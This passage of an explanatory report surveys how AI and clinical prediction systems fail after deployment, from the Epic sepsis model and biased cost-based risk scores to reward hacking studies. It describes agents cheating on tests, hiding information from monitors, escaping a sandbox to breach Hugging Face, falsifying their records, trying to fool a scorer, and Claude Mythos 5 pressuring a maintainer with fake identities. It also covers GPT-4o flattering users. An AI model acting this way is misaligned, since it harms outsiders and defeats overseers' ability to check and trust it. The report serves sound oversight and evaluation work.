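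Cheating can spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

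All such figures depend on detecting the cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Much like audits with planted flaws, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building loopholes into the tasks and using a program to detect when an agent exploits them. The program cannot detect the use of any other loopholes.

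### Rewarding only steps that people approve

Developers usually respond to a cheat by changing the reward so that the cheat no longer increases it. This works only for cheats they can recognise. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method from Google DeepMind that is meant to prevent multi-step cheats even when nobody can recognise them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

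reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with a judgment made in advance:

reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not see how things turned out. Take a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with invented numbers for the rewards:

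| Tests the model writes | Reward for valid tests | Chance that its program passes them | Total under ordinary training | Overseer's estimate | First-step score under MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 1 | 60% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 1 | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy. Under MONA, the score for the first step doesn't depend on how easy the second step is, so the model gains nothing by setting up a cheat for later. Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model with ordinary training earned more measured reward but did worse on good tests it had never seen, so a developer comparing the two models by measured reward would have picked the one that cheated.

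In a second experiment, the model reviewed simulated loan applications in which nationality affected how loans performed, while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes in a form the monitor missed, then use it to decide on the loan. In a third experiment, a simple agent on a grid learned to block a camera to score twice for the same job. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings. It still worked when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but cheating could return if the estimates drew on actual outcomes.

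MONA doesn't help with cheats that take a single step, such as flattery, which can please an overseer as easily as a user. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users. MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have marked that move down, and a model trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose cheats could do only limited harm.

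DeepSeek's objections to step-level rewards apply here too, since somebody has to decide what counts as a step and whether it is a good one. The experiments were also small, with two steps in the language-model versions. Hacker-Opus would be a much harder test, because breaking out of a sandbox to fetch an answer key takes a long series of actions that bring a reward only at the end.

### Where results are enough

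AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. More generally, according to Uesato and colleagues, feedback on results suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and feedback on steps suits other tasks. They mention computer chip layout, where a program can measure area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would take rare expertise.

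Computer-checked proofs fit the rule especially well. They are written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every line follows logically from earlier ones. The checker therefore tests the steps as well as the conclusion, and it rejects reasoning like "there are 2 days in a day". People can trust a proof that passes without understanding how the model found it. When a proof fails, the checker usually reports the line where the check failed, which gives the developer some feedback on steps without extra work.

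People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone wants a theorem about all even numbers above two but accidentally writes a condition that no number can meet, a model can prove the statement in a line or two and be rewarded. A mathematician can catch this mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Formal verification can check software in the same way, but most programmers have only tests, and a model can learn to pass those without solving the problem.

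## Field studies of deployed prediction systems

A hospital can't check a prediction that a patient will develop a dangerous infection until the outcome is known, and meanwhile its doctors treat the patient, which can change the outcome. Researchers who study a prediction system already in use therefore have to work out how much of its record comes from the system and how much from the people around it.

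### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model reads a patient's electronic record every 15 to 20 minutes and returns a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

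Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that Rudin's team could show to power engineers. It was a black box mainly because the company kept it proprietary.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). It triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis. In 183 of the flagged stays, the patient had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have sped up treatment in about one of every 38 flagged stays.

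Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that clinicians might have missed those 183 patients without the model, and that any threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. The second argument is a fair defence of the threshold, but the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

Most of the disagreement came from definitions. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. A hospital comparing vendors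 by AUROC would have needed to know Epic's definition as well as its score.

The study appeared in June 2021, about three years after the model's release. Very little of that time was spent waiting for outcomes, because a hospital usually knows within days or weeks whether a patient developed sepsis, whereas a lender has to wait to see whether a borrower repays. Less than a year of records was enough to expose the problem, and the last of those records was 20 months old at publication. The hospitals had the outcomes in their own computers, but it took years for somebody outside Epic to compare them with the scores and publish the result.

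### Predictions made before the doctors acted

Even 0.63 overstated the model's performance. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, the order raises the model's score at 2:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:55. An ordinary evaluation counts the higher score as a warning 35 minutes in advance, although the doctor had already acted.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how a sepsis model's performance changed when they counted only its earlier scores. They used 77,582 stays at one hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any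 of these suggests that a doctor suspects sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before doctors ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something before the criteria were met, so this row describes the usual situation.

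The Epic model's AUROC may also have fallen because an earlier cut-off gives the model less data. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record dropped from 79 to 22. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier lowers any model's AUROC by the same 0.09, reliance on doctors' suspicions accounts for only about 0.06 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15. This split is rough, and it doesn't matter to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors notice something.

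Kamran and colleagues combined outcomes with the times of doctors' orders and found that almost none of the model's accuracy came before doctors acted. Someone with the model's list of inputs could have suspected this problem much earlier, because the list included antibiotics, and a model that uses a treatment to predict a disease is likely to reflect what the doctor already suspects. But the list alone would not have shown how large the problem was.

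The model's performance also differed between hospitals. A 2023 study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, and the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUROC at these hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Combining these figures with those from the two Michigan studies gave an average of 0.65. That average probably overstates the model's performance, since it includes Kamran and colleagues' 0.62 and not their 0.47.

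### What Epic changed

A company spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. The study may still have influenced the project. Epic released the second version in August 2022. It uses the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of infection together with worsening organ function. Epic also replaced the weighted sum with a large collection of decision trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients.

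*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors acted, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it largely avoided the fault that Kamran and colleagues had found.

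Rudin might have expected a readable formula to do as well on data this noisy. The comparison doesn't show whether one would, because Epic changed the definition, the type of model and the local tuning together.

Alerts from the new version are still mostly false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts. The new version also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, which the model could not have helped with.

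The Sepsis-3 definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. The new version's correct warnings came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the definition, depending on the health system. However, clinicians answering a survey about sepsis probably suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. The model's correct warnings also came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order.

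The outside validation appeared three and a half years after the new version's release. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using that version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

### How alerts change the outcomes

Once doctors respond to a model's alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, give a formula for the distortion:

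true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a model flags 100, of whom 50 would develop a complication without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the complications. The records then contain 20 complications among the 100 flagged patients, so the alerts look 20% correct, and they would look even less accurate if treatment had prevented more complications. Using the model lowered the overall complication rate by 30 in 1,000, or 0.03, and the model flagged a tenth of the patients, so the formula gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.1 = 0.50, the correct share of flagged patients who would have had a complication without treatment.

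Ansari and colleagues used a published hospital model to simulate how treating patients in response to alerts affects the model's measured performance. As they increased the number of patients treated because of an alert and the success of the treatment, the measured AUROC fell steadily, although the model had not changed. A hospital that judged the model by its measured AUROC might therefore switch it off even though it was saving lives.

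The correction requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate rests on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. The correction also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't cover a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

For sepsis, the distortion can also run in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues count an infection as suspected only if doctors took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may lead a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason. The records would then show sepsis, and the alert would count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived and that every site was already using alerts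 from the old one. This makes a large distortion less likely, although prevented cases and wrongly labelled ones could partly cancel out.

A model can also harm patients while its accuracy improves. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates, the result could look like this:

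| | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | Model's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before, with everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, but the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would call this a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can occur under simple conditions, but don't estimate how common they are in real hospitals.

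### A score that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used scoring algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Cost and need differ when some people have trouble getting care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees a specialist every month and costs $8,000 a year, while the other can rarely get an appointment and costs $5,000. A perfect prediction of cost would rank the first patient higher, and the second may be left out of the programme because they had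 trouble getting appointments.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm was already affecting millions of people when they published.

The researchers found this fault by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the patients' records, and did not need the algorithm's weights. More testing of the usual kind would not have revealed it, because the recorded outcome was itself a cost. A reviewer with outside-the-box access could have seen before release that the training target was cost and questioned it, but would still have needed the health records to know how many patients the fault affected.

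### Chest X-rays and the cues around them

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) relied more on inspection in their study of chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 the way many researchers did at the time. The X-rays of infected patients came largely from different collections than those of other patients, so a network could do well by recognising where an X-ray came from. The networks scored very highly on held-out X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

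That drop revealed a fault but not its cause. Heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The researchers also used a second kind of network to alter images until the diagnosis flipped, and saw similar features change. As with the husky classifier that relied on snow, people could recognise the cue as irrelevant once they saw it. These were research models, not products used in hospitals, so the study shows how a fault can get through ordinary testing but does not measure harm to patients.

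Regulators don't always require evidence that would expose such a fault. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 226 of 521 AI medical devices authorised in the US, or 43%, had no published clinical validation data. In 2025, Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. A recall doesn't necessarily mean that a model's predictions were wrong, because companies also recall devices for ordinary software failures. The absence of a recall is even weaker evidence that the predictions were right, given how long the sepsis model stayed in use.

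Hospitals could fill some of the gap by testing tools on their own patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without doing so.

### Systems with a better record

Some systems did perform as their developers had reported. Patel and colleagues compared outside tests of five Epic tools with the company's own figures:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests |
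| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to intensive care, or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The first tool's average, based on more than 540,000 patients, almost matched Epic's figure, but individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so a hospital couldn't rely on the average. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate tools locally.

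The strongest claim of better patient outcomes is for a different sepsis system. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that thousands of health workers used the system over two years, and that its alerts let them begin treatment nearly two hours sooner. Liu and colleagues mention another sepsis system that hospitals linked to lower mortality by comparing mortality before and after its introduction.

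Comparisons like this can't fully separate the model's effect from everything else that changed. Ansari and colleagues point out that deaths may fall because of the season or because doctors have changed other parts of their practice. A hospital that installs a sepsis model has often just decided to take sepsis more seriously, and its outcomes might have improved without the model. If outcomes stay the same, the model may be poor, but it's also possible that doctors ignore it or that there is no effective treatment to give.

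Randomised trials avoid much of this. In one, researchers at MetroHealth in Cleveland randomised the use of Epic's first sepsis model in the emergency department and sent its warnings to pharmacists as well as clinicians. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes. The article appeared months after the study that found the model missed 67% of cases, but both results can be right. Emergency patients often arrive with sepsis already developing, which may make it easier to predict than sepsis that begins on a ward, and an alert to a pharmacist may speed up a treatment the doctor already has in mind. Kamran and colleagues report that researchers at another institution found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

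Outside medicine, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out suggested that it had little or no effect. The two results can't be compared directly, because the Georgia students got an adviser's help along with the prediction. In another trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the most suitable programme for each unemployed client. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the trial provided little evidence about whether the recommendations were any good.

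## Reports of individual failures and near-failures

A report on one failure usually can't show how often a system goes wrong, as a field study of thousands of patients can. But it often records details that the study's averages leave out, such as who noticed the fault, what they were looking at, and how much harm anyone could still prevent.

### Asthma and the pneumonia model

In the 1990s, US researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. They compared several kinds of model for predicting whether a patient would die (Cooper and colleagues, 1997). Neural networks predicted deaths better than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77, according to Caruana and colleagues (2015).

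Another model in the project learned if-then rules from the same records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that was keeping them alive.

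Testing on more old records would not have exposed the fault. Patients with asthma survived more often in those records too, so learning the rule would have improved a model's score. Deaths among asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent home on the model's advice could have exposed the fault.

The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have made an exception for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else the network had learned from the same records.

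Caruana and colleagues came back to the problem with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the risk of death, b is a constant, and training fits each f to the data. For a yes-or-no fact such as asthma, f is a single number. For age it is a curve, which can stay flat until 65 and then climb, whereas ordinary logistic regression has to use a straight line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −2.1, being 70 adds 0.4, and having asthma subtracts 0.5. A 70-year-old without asthma has a total of −1.7, which is a risk of about 15%. With asthma, the total is −2.2 and the risk is about 10%.

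A doctor can spot the problem from one number, because asthma contributes −0.5 whatever the patient's age. Nobody could read the two-neuron credit network one weight at a time like this. The 2015 model also included some pairs of facts, which a program can draw as coloured grids. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that nobody could read.

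The new model had also learned the asthma effect, and it gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason. Someone who finds such a term can set it to zero, or to whatever doctors think is right. Leaving asthma out of the training data would be a worse fix, because the model could learn part of the same effect from a related fact, such as wheezing on admission.

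The correct value has to come from medical knowledge, since the records can't show how asthmatic patients would have done without intensive care. If the same kind of distortion had exaggerated a risk that doctors already believed in, they would probably have accepted it without question. The rejected neural network had very likely learned the asthma rule, but nobody established that it had.

### The GPT-4o update

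On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and restoring it fully took about 24 hours.

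Flattery is visible in a model's output at once, so nobody had to wait for an outcome. The update still got through OpenAI's checks:

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
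| Conversations with expert testers | How the model comes across | Some felt it was slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery |
| A test for flattery | – | The release process had none |

OpenAI acted on the good scores despite the testers' unease. Its published guidelines already discouraged flattery, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A crude test would have taken little effort and required only black-box access. For instance, a tester could have submitted the same mediocre essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared the praise.

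OpenAI's explanation centres on how it had rewarded the model. Training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company didn't publish the weights, but invented ones show how a modest change can tip the balance:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total, ratings count for 20% | Total, ratings count for 40% |
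| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

At 20%, training favours the frank answer. At 40%, it favours the flattering one, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as training. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, and a much larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much attention to short-term feedback. A user rates an answer within seconds but may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good, so the rating measures the wrong thing, for much the same reason that early repayments can mislead a lender.

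This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published it within a week of withdrawing the update. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The company could correct the model quickly because it still had the old version. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people did.

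### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. AI agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

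In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the computing units that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

The company had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
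| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents misusing an internal service during a security test; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is unnecessary |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the service |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
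| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

Fortune (2026) stresses the last delay, in which OpenAI went a week without knowing what its agents had done. By the time it found out, Hugging Face had already cut off the agents. OpenAI could still shut them down, as they had moved on to its own infrastructure.

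All of these signs appeared in ordinary security logs, so nobody needed to read the model's weights to see them. OpenAI says its incident response leads didn't realise in early July how significant the message board was. OpenAI later had the models' written reasoning from training reviewed, which nobody had read before. It found that unauthorised probing of the training environment had increased over the course of one of the runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing.

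The test's unsolved tasks were also a warning sign. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. This 22% of the tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that couldn't pass a task honestly looked for ways to cheat, which is a form of reward hacking. If the impossible tasks had been removed beforehand, the agents would still have been able to cheat, but they would have had much less reason to.

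METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the only outside investigation, which three researchers carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. Their seven questions, agreed in advance, covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked or how far the compromise extended. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

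METR's researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where its report notes the removal. There were about 72 transcripts per researcher per day, and many were millions of tokens long, so the researchers left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

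METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though as far as METR could tell, it didn't. A developer who accepted OpenAI's account might hide the answers better, while METR's account would be more reason to worry about the grading.

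No law required a public account of the breach. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to report only narrowly defined critical incidents, involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and that the breach didn't qualify.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, while testing seven models on a security challenge in simulated networks. The 122 runs had internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in ten runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

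The maintainer refused. AISI noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. A more closely monitored trial might have caught this behavior beforehand. If runs were independent, ten of them would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such action. They weren't quite independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think that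 no legitimate solution existed, but Mythos 5 sometimes took unsanctioned actions without that mistake.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, took the summary of earlier work it relied on to continue the task, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With each edited summary, they let the model carry on while another program made up the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. They also separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

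With about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers were that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. A false belief about the maintainer therefore can't fully explain the attacks, at least if the model's answers show what it would have concluded during the task.

When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" on top of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit ban clearly reduced attacks far more than evidence of harm did.

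Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may account for part of its better behaviour, which makes the result hard to apply to real use.

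A developer who had asked Mythos 5 in advance whether it was acceptable to attack a stranger's project would probably have got the right answer but learned little about what it would do. Reading its reasoning during the task would have helped more, but not reliably. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, though many human programmers have such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, so someone who trusted the stated reasons would have concluded that the model thought it was in a game.

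### What investigators can recover afterwards

AISI could rerun Mythos 5 with one fact changed at a time, whereas METR could read what OpenAI's research model had written but couldn't ask it anything. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by this kind of difference in access. It uses "grey-box" to mean access to the records around a model, such as logs, rather than a partial view of its internals.

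| Access | What investigators can collect | What they can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and outputs only | Saved conversations, timing, the stated version of the model | How the system behaved; the cause only with low confidence |
| Deployment records | Logs, prompts, documents the model retrieved, records of its actions | A probable sequence of events, and a partial replay |
| Weights and training records | Saved versions of the model, training data and settings | In the best case, which part of the training led to the behaviour |

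In the GPT-4o case, the first row applies to a user who had saved flattering conversations. The user could show them to anyone but couldn't reproduce them once OpenAI had restored the old version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that companies may also update a model without saying so, and that outsiders have no accepted way to prove which version they were using. Someone with the second kind of access could check whether the flattery came from ChatGPT's standing instructions. Only OpenAI could retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery went away.

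Some evidence disappears quickly at every level. Systems rarely save a model's activations or the exact text in its context when it acted, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. The agents at OpenAI made collecting evidence harder by practising ways to falsify their own records. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of them were small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

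Surviving evidence can be hard to find. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

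### What single cases leave open

People hear about a failure only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. The asthma rule was found because one of the project's models happened to be readable, and nobody knows how many similar rules other hospitals' models contained. Hindsight also makes the alert of 27 June look like an obvious warning. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff investigated that year and rightly dismissed. If there were hundreds, stopping every test that caused one would have been expensive, and the decision to continue was less careless than it looks.

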